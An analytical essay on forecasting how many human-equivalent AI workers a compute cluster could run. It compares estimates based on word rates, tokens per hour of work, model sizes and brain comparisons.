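The weak point is that Model A would need 2,000 trillion training tokens, and developers may run out of good text long before that. Jacob Steinhardt took this into account in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), his forecast of the language models of 2030. He started from GPT-3, whose training took as much arithmetic as 3,400 years of nonstop thinking at 500 tokens per minute. He guessed that training a 2030 model would take 10²⁸ FLOP, about 33,000 times as much as GPT-3. He multiplied the 3,400 years by the square root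 of 33,000, which is about 180, and then by 4, because GPT-3 was four times too big for the amount of computation used to train it. The result is 2.5 million years of thinking.

If high-quality text were a hard limit, though, the ratio of computing power used for training to that used for running the model would grow only 8-fold, not 180-fold. Text that models write for their own training raises this ratio, because generating it also takes computing power. Steinhardt settled on 1.8 million years, and thought there was an even chance that the true figure was between 400,000 and 10 million. If training takes at most 1.2 years, the developer could run at least 1.5 million copies at human speed.

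He also forecast how fast each copy would run. He timed GPT-4 counting upwards from 1 and got about 370 words per minute, close to his figure of 380 for human thought. His median guess for 2030 was five times human speed, with a 50% chance of between 0.5 and 20 times. After more than ten hours studying the trends, he was very uncertain whether bigger models would slow the copies down more than better chips would speed them up. A developer could also run fewer copies at a higher speed, and he calculated that they could reach 125 times human speed if total output fell fivefold.

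He says that 1.8 million copies at five times human speed could do the whole 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, but this is true only if the cluster also finished training in about 2.4 months. If training took 1.2 years, the work would take 1.2 years too.

### A hundred million researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, got a much bigger number for 2027 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He started from a price instead of a parameter count. GPT-4 Turbo cost about $0.03 per thousand tokens, or $1 for 33,000. He assumed that an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100, costs $1 an hour, so each one would generate about 33,000 tokens an hour. He also assumed that a leading company would have tens of millions of A100 equivalents, which together could generate about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks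 at 100 tokens per minute, or 6,000 per hour, that matches the thinking of roughly 200 million people. He set aside half the chips for experiments, which left enough to match 100 million people.

Much of the gap between Aschenbrenner and Davidson comes from the human word rates they assume. Aschenbrenner assumes 100 tokens per minute, a sixth of Davidson's rate and a fifth of Steinhardt's. He calls this a rough order-of-magnitude estimate and suggests thinking about your internal monologue. At Davidson's 10 tokens per second, Aschenbrenner's trillion tokens per hour would be enough for only 28 million people.

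Aschenbrenner's other big assumption is that the best models of 2027 would cost about the same per token as GPT-4 Turbo. One reason he gave was that GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than GPT-3 had when it came out, although it was a far better model. He also argued that better algorithms would cancel the growth in cost that Chinchilla scaling predicts. If "effective compute", which counts both extra hardware and better algorithms, rises 10,000 times, the square-root rule makes the model 100 times as expensive to run. But if algorithms supplied half of that rise on a logarithmic scale, they contributed a factor of 100. If they also save as much in running a model as in training it, the cost per token stays flat. Aschenbrenner admits that savings in training don't always carry over to running the model.

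Using price to estimate hardware also makes the estimate more cautious than it looks. If an A100 costs $1 an hour, his figures imply that it produces about 9 tokens per second. At 10¹² FLOP per token, the chip would be running at only 3 percent of its peak speed. The price presumably includes OpenAI's profit and the cost of idle chips.

Amodei gave less detail. He wrote that by about 2027, the computers used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Multiplying the copies by the speed gives at least tens of millions of human equivalents, roughly in line with Aschenbrenner's figure. He based the speed on the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Writing a 400-word page in 20 seconds is 1,200 words per minute, which is more than 20 times as fast as a typical typist but only about three times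 Steinhardt's figure for thought. Amodei's range compares models with people reading and writing, and a comparison with thinking would give a much lower number.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. The number seems to be illustrative rather than newly calculated. A reader commenting on *Machines of Loving Grace* fairly objected that Amodei's earlier figure appears to stay at about a million AIs for five to ten years, when the number would presumably keep growing.

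### From thousands to billions

*Counting AGIs* put these approaches side by side in late 2024. The essay takes projections of training budgets from Epoch AI, assumes that each training run lasts 100 days, and works out how many AGIs the same cluster could run. It uses four human rates, from 1.16 tokens per second for typing to 13.3 for Davidson's 10 words. With the highest rate, its methods give these populations for 2030:

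| Assumption about running costs | AGIs in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Same ratio of training cost to cost per token as GPT-3 | 7,800 |
| 100 times GPT-4's size, on 102 million H100s | 20 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per AGI, from Carlsmith's brain estimate | 22 million |
| Same cost per token as GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost 800,000, even though they use similar hardware and the same human word rate. Almost all of the difference comes from the estimates of how much computation each token will take.

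The first row can be ignored because nobody would build the model it describes. A fixed ratio means the model trains on no more text than GPT-3 did, about 300 billion tokens, and all the extra computing power goes into making it bigger. It would have about 10¹⁷ parameters, a thousand times as many as Model A. The essay itself calls this its least appealing method.

The last row extends Aschenbrenner's assumption much further. It multiplies an estimate of ChatGPT's traffic, about 9 million tokens per second, by the growth in training budgets, about 9,000-fold by 2030. This assumes that a model trained with 9,000 times as much computing power needs no more computing power per token to run. It also assumes that OpenAI could have produced no more tokens than people asked for.

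The agreement between the two middle rows depends on the year, so they don't independently confirm each other. Davidson's square-root rule also gives about 21 million for 2030, because a compute-optimal model of that year would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 13.3 tokens per second. A compute-optimal model from a few years later would need more, while the brain estimate would not change. The chip-based row is also very sensitive to its hardware forecast. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* gives a range of 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents, and that range alone would move the answer from about 4 million to 77 million.

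The essay then averages all its results, across methods and years, and gets 2.8 billion AGIs, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest results. I wouldn't put any weight on either number, since the methods contradict each other and the amount of hardware differs greatly between years.

Readers of the essay also objected that a company with AGI wouldn't limit itself to its own training cluster. It could earn so much from each chip that it would outbid almost everybody else for rented ones, until most of the world's suitable hardware was running AGIs. Long contracts would slow this down. Renting more chips would increase the number of copies running but not the computing power each copy needs.

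### Inputs that are already out of date

Several of these forecasts are for 2027 or 2030, so it's too early to check them, but some of their inputs have already changed.

Davidson's growth rule was the least accurate. It implied that GPT-5 would have about 5 trillion parameters and use all of them for every token. Epoch AI guesses that the real GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion for each token, 17 to 100 times fewer. Developers switched to mixtures of experts and trained smaller models on more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a flat cost per token was more accurate, at least up to GPT-5.

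Steinhardt's speed measurements went out of date within months. He timed GPT-4 at 493 tokens per minute in April 2023. According to a later comment on his forecast, a newer version of GPT-4 ran at around 3,000 tokens per minute shortly after its release, then slowed to about 1,200. Even 1,200 is probably too fast to fit his idea that GPT-4 thinks at human speed. His training budget for 2030 now looks low. *Counting AGIs* projects a budget 19 times higher, which would mean about four times as many copies under the square-root rule.

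He also wrote that the models of 2023 could produce only a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got stuck. In January 2026, Amodei cited METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completes about half of the tasks that take a person four hours. Models now generate very long chains of reasoning to do such work, which makes it harder to defend the assumption all these forecasts share.

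### Is a model's token worth as much as a person's?

Davidson's calculation gives the number of streams of text a cluster can produce. That number is only a good estimate of how many workers the cluster can replace if a token from the model accomplishes as much as a token from a person.

Steinhardt saw the problem and thought it could bias the comparison in either direction. A model's output is often finished code or an argument with references, which would take a person much longer to write than to think. But the models of 2023 were wordy, and people think in fragments that would be about ten times longer as full sentences. Aschenbrenner expected future models to use more tokens, but argued that he had already allowed for this by pricing a human equivalent at 100 tokens per minute. I don't think that works, because his rate is a guess about how many tokens a person thinks, and we can't infer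 from it how many a model needs to do the same job.

*Counting AGIs* handles the problem with a factor it calls capabilities per token. A value of 1 means a model needs as many tokens as a person would, and a value of 0.01 means it needs 100 times as many. (The essay's printed formula multiplies the cost per AGI by this factor, so a worse model would give a larger population. The tables correctly multiply the population by the factor.) At 0.01, Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4 would do the work of 3,000 people. The essay considers values down to 0.00001, which would reduce its more reasonable estimates for 2030 to a few hundred AGIs.

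The value will probably be below 1 for the first human-level systems, because developers can already generate an enormous number of tokens and will use them if it helps. A model can think for longer, try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or split the work among many copies. So the first system that can do a professional's job will probably only just manage it, by using far more tokens than a person would. Davidson similarly says in his longer report on AI progress that the AGI workforce might at first be smaller than the human one because each AGI would be so expensive to run.

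This could change quickly afterwards, since developers would have a strong incentive to cut the waste. *Counting AGIs* points out that a well-designed system shouldn't spend hours searching for the name of an actor it already knows. The factor will also vary a lot between jobs, so an average could be badly wrong for any one of them.

The usual reply to the objection is that you can measure the factor by giving a model jobs that take a person an hour and counting the tokens it uses. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for such jobs. Dividing Davidson's human rate of 36,000 tokens per hour by those counts gives a factor of about 0.04 to 0.4, while Aschenbrenner's rate of 6,000 gives 0.006 to 0.06. Both forecasters would still arrive at the same computing power, because the human word rate cancels out of the calculation, leaving the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that the model needs for each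 hour of human work.

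## The third view: count the tokens that a human hour of work takes

The third view is that we should measure the computation needed to do an hour of human work by counting the tokens a model uses on a job that takes a person an hour. Similarly, an employer who pays for an hour of programming wants a working program and doesn't care how many words went through the programmer's head. The count includes tokens used on wordiness and dead ends, and it is low when the model goes straight to the answer.

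The conversion is short:

- FLOP per human hour = tokens per human hour of work × 2 × active parameters

Dividing by 3,600 gives the FLOP/s needed to keep pace with the person.

### Seven million workers at OpenAI

Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla made this kind of estimate for OpenAI in October 2025. They needed to know how many tokens the company produces in a day and how many tokens correspond to a day of human work.

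They estimated the daily tokens from hardware and from usage. Based on press reports, they estimated that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s and used about 44 percent of it, or 480,000 H100s' worth, to run models. That gives 10²⁵ FLOP a day, or very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens if each GPT-5 token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. For the usage estimate, they extrapolated ChatGPT's traffic to 4 billion messages a day. They assumed 4,000 tokens per message, which makes 16 trillion tokens, and other companies' use of the model brings the total to about 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

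Epoch AI checked this against the 35 trillion tokens a day that Google's models reportedly processed. Google's count probably includes the tokens its models read as well as those they wrote, which weakens the check. If they read eight tokens for each one they wrote, a ratio Epoch AI used for Google in 2026, they wrote about 4 trillion a day.

The number of workers then depends on the conversion:

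| Basis | Tokens per eight-hour day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought at 380 words per minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, 100,000 tokens per human hour | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, 1 million tokens per human hour | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI combined the thinking-speed and task-based conversions because it was unsure how much human thought a GPT-5 token corresponds to. Its combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and an interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, about a 750-fold range. The median is close to the middle of the task-based range and far below the thinking-speed estimate.

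### The gap with the brain estimate

In its post, Epoch AI describes the brain-based count of 100,000 workers as "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate of 7 million, but it is only 70 times smaller. The mistake may be left over from an earlier draft. In a bibliographic record, the post's summary refers to "tens of millions of digital workers", and a ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million.

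Even a factor of 70 overstates the disagreement, because the two methods use different working days. The brain calculation gives the number of brains that could run around the clock, while the token calculation gives the number of people working eight hours a day. A hundred thousand brains running nonstop would do the work of 300,000 such people, or nearly 350,000 before rounding. When both results are expressed as people working eight-hour days, they differ by a factor of about 20.

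The computing power per worker shows the same thing. Sharing 10²⁵ FLOP a day among 7 million workers gives each about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s over an eight-hour day. This is a twentieth of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain but still within his mechanistic range, so the two views are compatible. They also describe different abilities, since a brain can do everything a person does while Epoch AI's workers can do only what GPT-5 does.

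### What an hour's task means for Models A and B

GPT-5's 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour's task work out at 28 to 278 tokens per second, or 3 to 28 times the reference rate:

| | 10 tokens per second | 28 tokens per second | 278 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, FLOP/s | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Model B, FLOP/s | 10¹² | 2.8 × 10¹² | 2.8 × 10¹³ |

The table assumes that both models need as many tokens as GPT-5. A much larger model might solve the same problem with less trial and error, so the figures for Model A may be too high. If the job can be split evenly, 3 to 28 copies running at 10 tokens per second each can also do it together.

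According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents (models that work through a task step by step with software tools) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write the code all at once. This speed is hard to reconcile with the top of the token range. An agent that used a million tokens in 15 minutes would be generating about 1,100 per second, while Epoch AI's work on token supply assumes that users expect at least 35 per second. The quick successes may use far fewer than a million tokens, or the counts may include tokens that the model only read.

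### Reading costs and long contexts

Agents read far more than they write. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, quotes the totals for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR compared agents with human experts. In an average eight-hour run, an agent read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000. That is about 3.6 million tokens read and 62,000 written per hour. The written figure is below the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

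Most of this reading is repetition, since an agent typically resends the whole history of the job to the model each time it acts. A server can avoid most of the arithmetic by saving its intermediate results for the earlier text in a KV cache. Without the cache, the run would take about 59 times as much arithmetic as the output tokens alone. Counting only output tokens therefore assumes that the cache works almost perfectly. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a 2026 blog post, makes this assumption openly. It also gives each digital employee 100 tokens per second because leading agents run at that speed, which doesn't measure how many tokens a person's work requires.

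Even with a perfect cache, the chips still have to fetch the stored results for every new token, so long contexts cut output sharply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40 percent of global AI computing power, could generate 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 on 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million on 128,000-token prompts. If each human equivalent needs 28 to 278 tokens per second, those chips could run 72 million to 720 million workers at once with the short prompts and 1.8 million to 18 million with the long ones. The long prompts are the better guide for agents, because coding agents in 2026 routinely work with more than 100,000 tokens of context, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems. Context length changes the number of workers 40-fold, more than the tenfold uncertainty about tokens per task.

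Milkweed's own estimate, worked backward from prices, is about 0.5 hours on one H100 for each hour of expert labour, on tasks that models can already do. Epoch AI's figures imply about 0.2 hours. The two estimates are encouragingly close, but both use METR's tasks, so an error in those would affect both.

### The ratio rises with difficulty

The number of tokens an agent uses per human hour varies with the length of the task, so you can't measure it on short jobs and apply it to long ones. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord examined METR's data on how performance grows with spending. He found that GPT-5 cost about nine times as much per human hour on two-hour tasks as on 45-minute tasks. For xAI's Grok 4, the cost per human hour rose about 32-fold between its most efficient point and the start of its plateau, where more spending hardly helps.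 A single model's cost is roughly proportional to its tokens, so the tokens per human hour must have risen by similar factors. Ord suspected that the prices METR used for OpenAI's models were too high, but that wouldn't affect the ratio between GPT-5's costs at the two task lengths.

Epoch AI used hour-long tasks, which were well within GPT-5's ability. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete about half of the tasks that take people 2 hours and 17 minutes. Tasks near that limit would take many more tokens per human hour, and it is hard to estimate how many from a count on easier tasks.

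Later measurements don't settle whether newer agents need more tokens or fewer. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from late 2025, up to 32 million tokens per attempt at a task, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. The model's 50 percent limit was 2 hours and 42 minutes. Using 5 million tokens on a task of that length would come to 1.9 million per human hour, almost twice the top of Epoch AI's range. But METR warns against comparing token counts between models, and the software it used to run this model consumed extra tokens with every action.

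In a note on measuring agents' abilities, METR (2026) quotes two papers that differ on this point. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by doing more tasks more reliably, rather than by becoming more efficient. Folkerts and colleagues, who tested agents on simulated cyberattacks, thought the newer models were also more efficient.

Companies' token bills are another possible source, but they don't show how much work the tokens produced. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's staff used about 1 million output tokens per person per day in 2026. That is within Epoch AI's range of 0.8 to 8 million for a day's work, but it doesn't confirm the range, because the staff were also working themselves. Some of Apple's engineers reportedly had a daily allowance that would buy 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, but an allowance only limits spending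 and doesn't show how many tokens they used.

### Failed attempts, waiting and easy jobs

A fair count has to include the tokens spent on failed attempts. METR describes a measure called cost of pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt takes 500,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, each success takes a million tokens on average. This calculation works only if someone can recognise a success, and if each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed.

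GPT-5's record suggests that repeated attempts often don't have such a chance. METR reports that, on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For the tasks it always failed, dividing by the success rate gives an infinite token count. Leaving those tasks out gives a finite count, but only for work that the model can do.

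Waiting also distorts the ratio. A programmer's hour includes the minutes spent watching tests run, but an agent generates no tokens while it waits. A job with a lot of waiting will therefore use few tokens per human hour, even if the thinking it requires takes a lot of computing power. The tests and experiments may also need a lot of computing power themselves, which METR thinks an ideal measure would include.

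The human times are uncertain too. METR mostly pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, but they lack the background knowledge of someone who does that work every day, so METR says its times are probably too long. If a regular employee would need only 20 minutes for one of its hour-long tasks, the true number of tokens per human hour is three times as high.

These are also mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and other work can give very different ratios. Translation is an extreme case, because the model can write the answer almost directly. If a translator takes an hour over 500 words, the model has to write only about 670 tokens, while a person thinking at 380 words per minute would get through 30,000 tokens in that hour. Jobs the model can't do at all have no ratio. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none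 met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on its index of AI capabilities.

### Why human-level copies may be scarce at first

The first system to match human experts will probably be working close to its limit, where each hour of human work takes the most tokens. Earlier forecasts implied that the computers used to train such a system could run tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* that the number could be far smaller if the system reaches expert level only by reasoning at great length.

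In his example, a top expert earns $300 an hour, and the first AI as good as that expert costs ten times as much, or $3,000 for each hour of expert work. He extrapolates OpenAI's spending on computing power to about $15 million an hour three years later, which would pay for the work of 5,000 experts working continuously. People work only about a quarter of the hours in a week, so this equals the work of 20,000 full-time experts.

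The effect is just as strong in Davidson's calculation for GPT-4, which gave 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second. If each human equivalent needed 278 tokens per second, the same cluster could support about 11,000 human equivalents. If each needed 10,000 per second, or 36 million tokens for each hour of work, the cluster could support 300.

How much this matters depends on how long the scarcity lasts. Greenblatt pointed out that GPT-4o mini, which came about a year and a half after GPT-4, was about 100 times cheaper and perhaps as capable, which is roughly a 20-fold improvement per year. He expected AI-assisted research to speed this up. With a 50-fold improvement, his 20,000 experts would become a million within a year. A more recent figure, from Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page in September 2026, is that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold per year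 since 2023. At that rate, going from 20,000 to a million would take about a year and a half, even with no increase in spending.

One reader replied that if the shortage lasted only three months, the strategic outcome would be much the same. Greenblatt agreed that it might be that short but thought it would still matter. Once expert-level work became cheaper, a developer might be able to run a substantially superhuman system for the original price of an expert-level one. The developer would then have both a large expert-level workforce and a small number of much more capable systems. He also noted that long reasoning won't always be the best use of scarce chips, since a developer might get more done by running weaker or faster copies on a larger number of easier tasks.

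## How many parameters a human-level model must use for each token

Model A uses 100 trillion parameters for each token and Model B uses 50 billion. People who disagree about what hardware a human-level model needs mostly disagree about where its parameter count per token would fall between these two figures, or whether it would fall outside them. Existing models show how much a model of a given size can do, but not how big a human-level model has to be.

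### How big the models of 2025 and 2026 are

Companies that let anyone download their models usually publish the sizes. The table gives the figures for some of the leading ones and for two smaller models for contrast, plus an outside estimate for one closed model.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |
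| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 5% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | over 50 billion (inferred) | about 2% or more |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 16 billion | 2% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 5% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (dense) | 128 billion | 128 billion | 100% |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | unknown | 50 to 300 billion | unknown |

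Total parameter counts have grown quickly. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives 675 billion for the French company's largest model, and about seven months later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion. Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* reports that another Chinese developer, MiniMax, was working on a model with 2.7 trillion. The number of active parameters has grown much less, from 41 billion in Mistral's December 2025 model to about 49 billion in its successor, according to Gerke's *Large 4*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also gives 49 billion for the largest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Model B is therefore a fair description of a large open model in 2026.

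The figure for Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website that the model uses 16 of its 896 experts, or blocks of parameters, for each token. If the experts held all 2.8 trillion parameters, 50 billion would be active. The real number is higher because some parts of the model run for every token.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 is an outside estimate from 2025, and newer closed models could be considerably bigger. DeepSeek calls its closed competitors "giant", but it presumably doesn't know their sizes either.

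### Storage without arithmetic

A mixture of experts can grow with little increase in computation per token because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. In each layer of a transformer, the vector for the current token goes through an attention step and then through a feed-forward block, which holds most of the layer's parameters. A dense model has one such block per layer. A mixture of experts has many of them side by side, plus a small matrix called the router. The router scores every expert for the current token, only the highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The next token may go to different experts. Doubling the number of experts roughly doubles what the model can store but hardly changes the arithmetic per token.

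Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* gives enough detail to work out how one model divides up. It has 119 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active, and it sends each token to 4 of 128 experts. If x is the number of parameters in the experts, the parts that always run hold 119 − x billion, so:

119 − x + (4/128)x = 6

This gives about 117 billion parameters in the experts and 2.4 billion in the rest. Each token uses all of the 2.4 billion and about 3.6 billion of the 117 billion.

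Mistral Medium 3.5, a dense model that NVIDIA (2026) offers with 4-bit weights, needs 256 billion FLOP for each token. Mistral Large 4 is eight times as big but needs only 98 billion.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in the main network and another 196 billion in a lookup memory called Engram. The computer fetches only a few entries from Engram for each token, so this memory adds very little arithmetic.

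The extra storage seems to help mostly with knowledge. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash did worse than V4-Pro on tests of factual knowledge, which it attributes to V4-Flash's smaller number of parameters, but about as well on reasoning tests when it could think for longer. V4-Flash has fewer active parameters as well as fewer in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storage. But it fits the general picture that a model needs parameters to store facts about the world and doesn't need to multiply by all of them to write one word.

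### The case that brain size is unnecessary

The most direct argument that a human-level model could be small is that small models already do a lot of expert work. V4-Pro and Mistral Large 4 use about one parameter per token for every 2,000 synapses in a human brain. V4.1-Flash uses one for every 6,000, and DeepSeek claims that it matches the best closed models on most benchmarks and can complete over 95 percent of real-world tasks. DeepSeek is describing its own product, and the 95 percent figure is hard to believe for whole jobs, because the highest-ranked closed models all fell short when Epoch AI tried them on its own staff's work. Even so, it would be strange if a model could write working software with a six-thousandth as many parameters per token as the brain has synapses, but needed thousands of times more to do the rest of a programmer's job.

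The size needed for a given ability also keeps falling. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash (the model before its final training) is comparable to that of V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the total parameters. DeepSeek says it has a quarter of V4-Pro's active parameters, a figure that seems to average the 16 billion it uses when writing and the 8 billion it uses when reading. When writing, it uses about a third as many as V4-Pro. DeepSeek partly credits better training data, so the number of parameters a task needs evidently depends on the quality of the training.

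The most reliable way to get a good small model is often to build a good large one first and train the small one to imitate it. If that remains true, the first human-level model could be much bigger than models that do the same work a year or two later.

A smaller model may also need more tokens, which cancels some of the saving. V4-Flash has 3.8 times fewer active parameters than V4-Pro, so it saves arithmetic on a hard problem only if it generates fewer than 3.8 times as many tokens. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on small models in *Scale or Reason?*. They had one large model answer the same questions with and without written-out reasoning, and trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on each kind of answer. On open-ended maths problems, a model with 3 billion parameters that reasoned scored 55, while a model with 14 billion that answered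 directly scored 54. But the reasoning models wrote about seven times as much on open-ended tasks. At that ratio, the small model would use about 1.5 times as much arithmetic as the large one.

Boizard and colleagues found that a larger model without reasoning usually did better than a smaller model with reasoning that used the same computing power. Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks and in models of at least 7 billion parameters. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about models a thousand times bigger, but they are a good reason to distrust a parameter count given without a token count.

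If a small network is enough, the brain's size needs explaining. One suggestion from AI forums is that animals have to react quickly using slow neurons. A gazelle can't take five seconds to work out how to move its legs, so its brain has time for only a few steps in a row. Evolution would then favour very wide networks that work in parallel, even if a narrower network with more steps could do the same work with fewer connections. Much of the brain also handles seeing and moving, which a model that drafts contracts can mostly skip.

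Brains vary more than you'd expect if every synapse mattered. Some children who lose half of their brain early in life develop surprisingly well, and ravens and parrots are about as clever as some much larger-brained mammals. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, lists these facts as puzzles, but Branwen's own answer is that brains are oversized for a reason.

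### The case that it may be needed

Current models fall short of human experts, though bigger models generally come closer. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash still trails on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Moonshot admits that Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, is weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A need for more parameters could explain these gaps, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the closed models are better because they're bigger. A lack of expert knowledge is also a reason to add total parameters rather than active ones.

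Stronger evidence is how much text the models need. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, or about 34 trillion words. That is around 340,000 times as much text as BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words that researchers use to study learning from child-sized amounts of language. If a brain can learn from so much less, its size may be the reason.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen rejects the usual explanations for the difference. He doubts that it comes from the huge amount of data people get through their eyes and ears, because most of that data is repetitive, as when someone spends an afternoon in front of a screen, and blind or deaf people often have normal reasoning ability. He also doubts that children learn faster because they choose what to study, since they often choose to watch the same video several hundred times. Nor does he accept that the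 brain has a much better learning rule, because nobody has found one that clearly beats the method engineers use.

Branwen proposes instead that current models are too small for what they have to learn, so they learn shortcuts. A model can predict its training text very well by memorising it and picking up superficial patterns, and further training then does little to move it towards the underlying rule. A network with far more parameters than the problem seems to require has many more ways to get from the shortcut to the rule. For that to happen, developers would have to stop it from memorising, for example by making very large changes to its weights at regular intervals during training.

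There are two main pieces of support for this:

- When researchers train a small network on simple arithmetic, it sometimes memorises all the examples and fails on new ones, and then, after much more training, starts getting the new ones right. Researchers call this grokking. The networks that do it are usually much larger than the problem seems to need.
- Tiny changes to an image can make a neural network mislabel it, although a person would barely notice them. One mathematical argument is that a network needs a very large number of parameters to draw smooth boundaries between categories, and that with too few the boundaries are crude and easy to cross. The rough estimates suggest that image models are at least 100 times too small. Branwen extends this to language and gets perhaps 100 trillion parameters for a network like GPT-3.

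Branwen guesses that a human-like model would be a dense network with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion. This would be Model A or something like it.

Branwen presents this hypothesis as speculative, and the evidence for it is thin. Grokking is mostly known from toy problems, and the estimate for language is extrapolated from images. Branwen also concedes that artificial networks learn about as efficiently as people in several comparisons where both start with the same information, which weakens the case that there is a gap in learning efficiency for size to explain.

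Even if Branwen is right, a model may need to be enormous only during training. Once it has learned the right rules, developers might be able to compress it into a smaller model, as they often do now. But Branwen expects the big models to be "more resistant to cloning", which might mean they would also be hard to compress.

If the hypothesis is right, there would be far fewer copies of a model that learned from as little text as a child than forecasters expect. Training 100 trillion parameters on 100 million words takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP per pass, so about 250 passes would take as much computing power as GPT-4's training. Each copy of the finished model would need 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run at 10 tokens per second. A cluster that did the 250 passes in 115 days could therefore run only about 1,000 copies, compared with the hundreds of thousands that Davidson calculated for GPT-4.

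### A brain-sized model that is mostly idle

The comparison so far, between synapses and active parameters, may be the wrong one because most synapses are silent at any moment. At the spike rates in Carlsmith's estimate, only 1 to 10 percent of synapses receive a spike during the tenth of a second that a token takes at the reference rate. A mixture-of-experts model uses a similar share of its parameters for each token, so it seems more natural to match the number of synapses to a model's total parameters.

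Suppose, then, that a model has 100 trillion parameters in total and uses 5 percent of them for each token:

- active parameters = 0.05 × 10¹⁴ = 5 × 10¹²
- FLOP per token = 2 × 5 × 10¹² = 10¹³
- FLOP/s at 10 tokens per second = 10¹⁴

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 50 billion | 10¹² |
| Brain-sized, 5% active | 5 trillion | 10¹⁴ |
| Dense, 10 trillion (Branwen's lower figure) | 10 trillion | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
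| Model A | 100 trillion | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

The sparse brain-sized model needs 100 times as much arithmetic as Model B and a twentieth as much as Model A. If it used 3 percent of its weights for each token, as V4-Pro does, it would need about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. All 100 trillion weights would still have to be in memory, however few each token uses.

The result falls inside the range Carlsmith got by counting spikes, but the agreement isn't independent support for either number. If the active share is the share of synapses that receive a spike during one token, a faster token rate means a smaller share, so the token rate cancels out. This leaves synapses × spikes per second × 2 FLOP, which is Carlsmith's formula with 2 FLOP per spike.

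The analogy is imperfect. A brain can use any scattered set of synapses, while a mixture of experts switches whole blocks on and off, because chips are efficient only with large, regular tables. Engineers might therefore have to activate more than 5 percent to get the same benefit. The analogy also doesn't apply to Branwen's proposal, which calls for a dense network. The estimate should be something like 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if the brain's size is for storage, but closer to Model A if all those parameters have to work together.

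### When a token doesn't cost two operations per parameter

These estimates all assume 2 FLOP per active parameter. This rule needs a few corrections, which are small compared with the 2,000-fold gap between the models but can easily change the cost of hardware by a factor of two or three.

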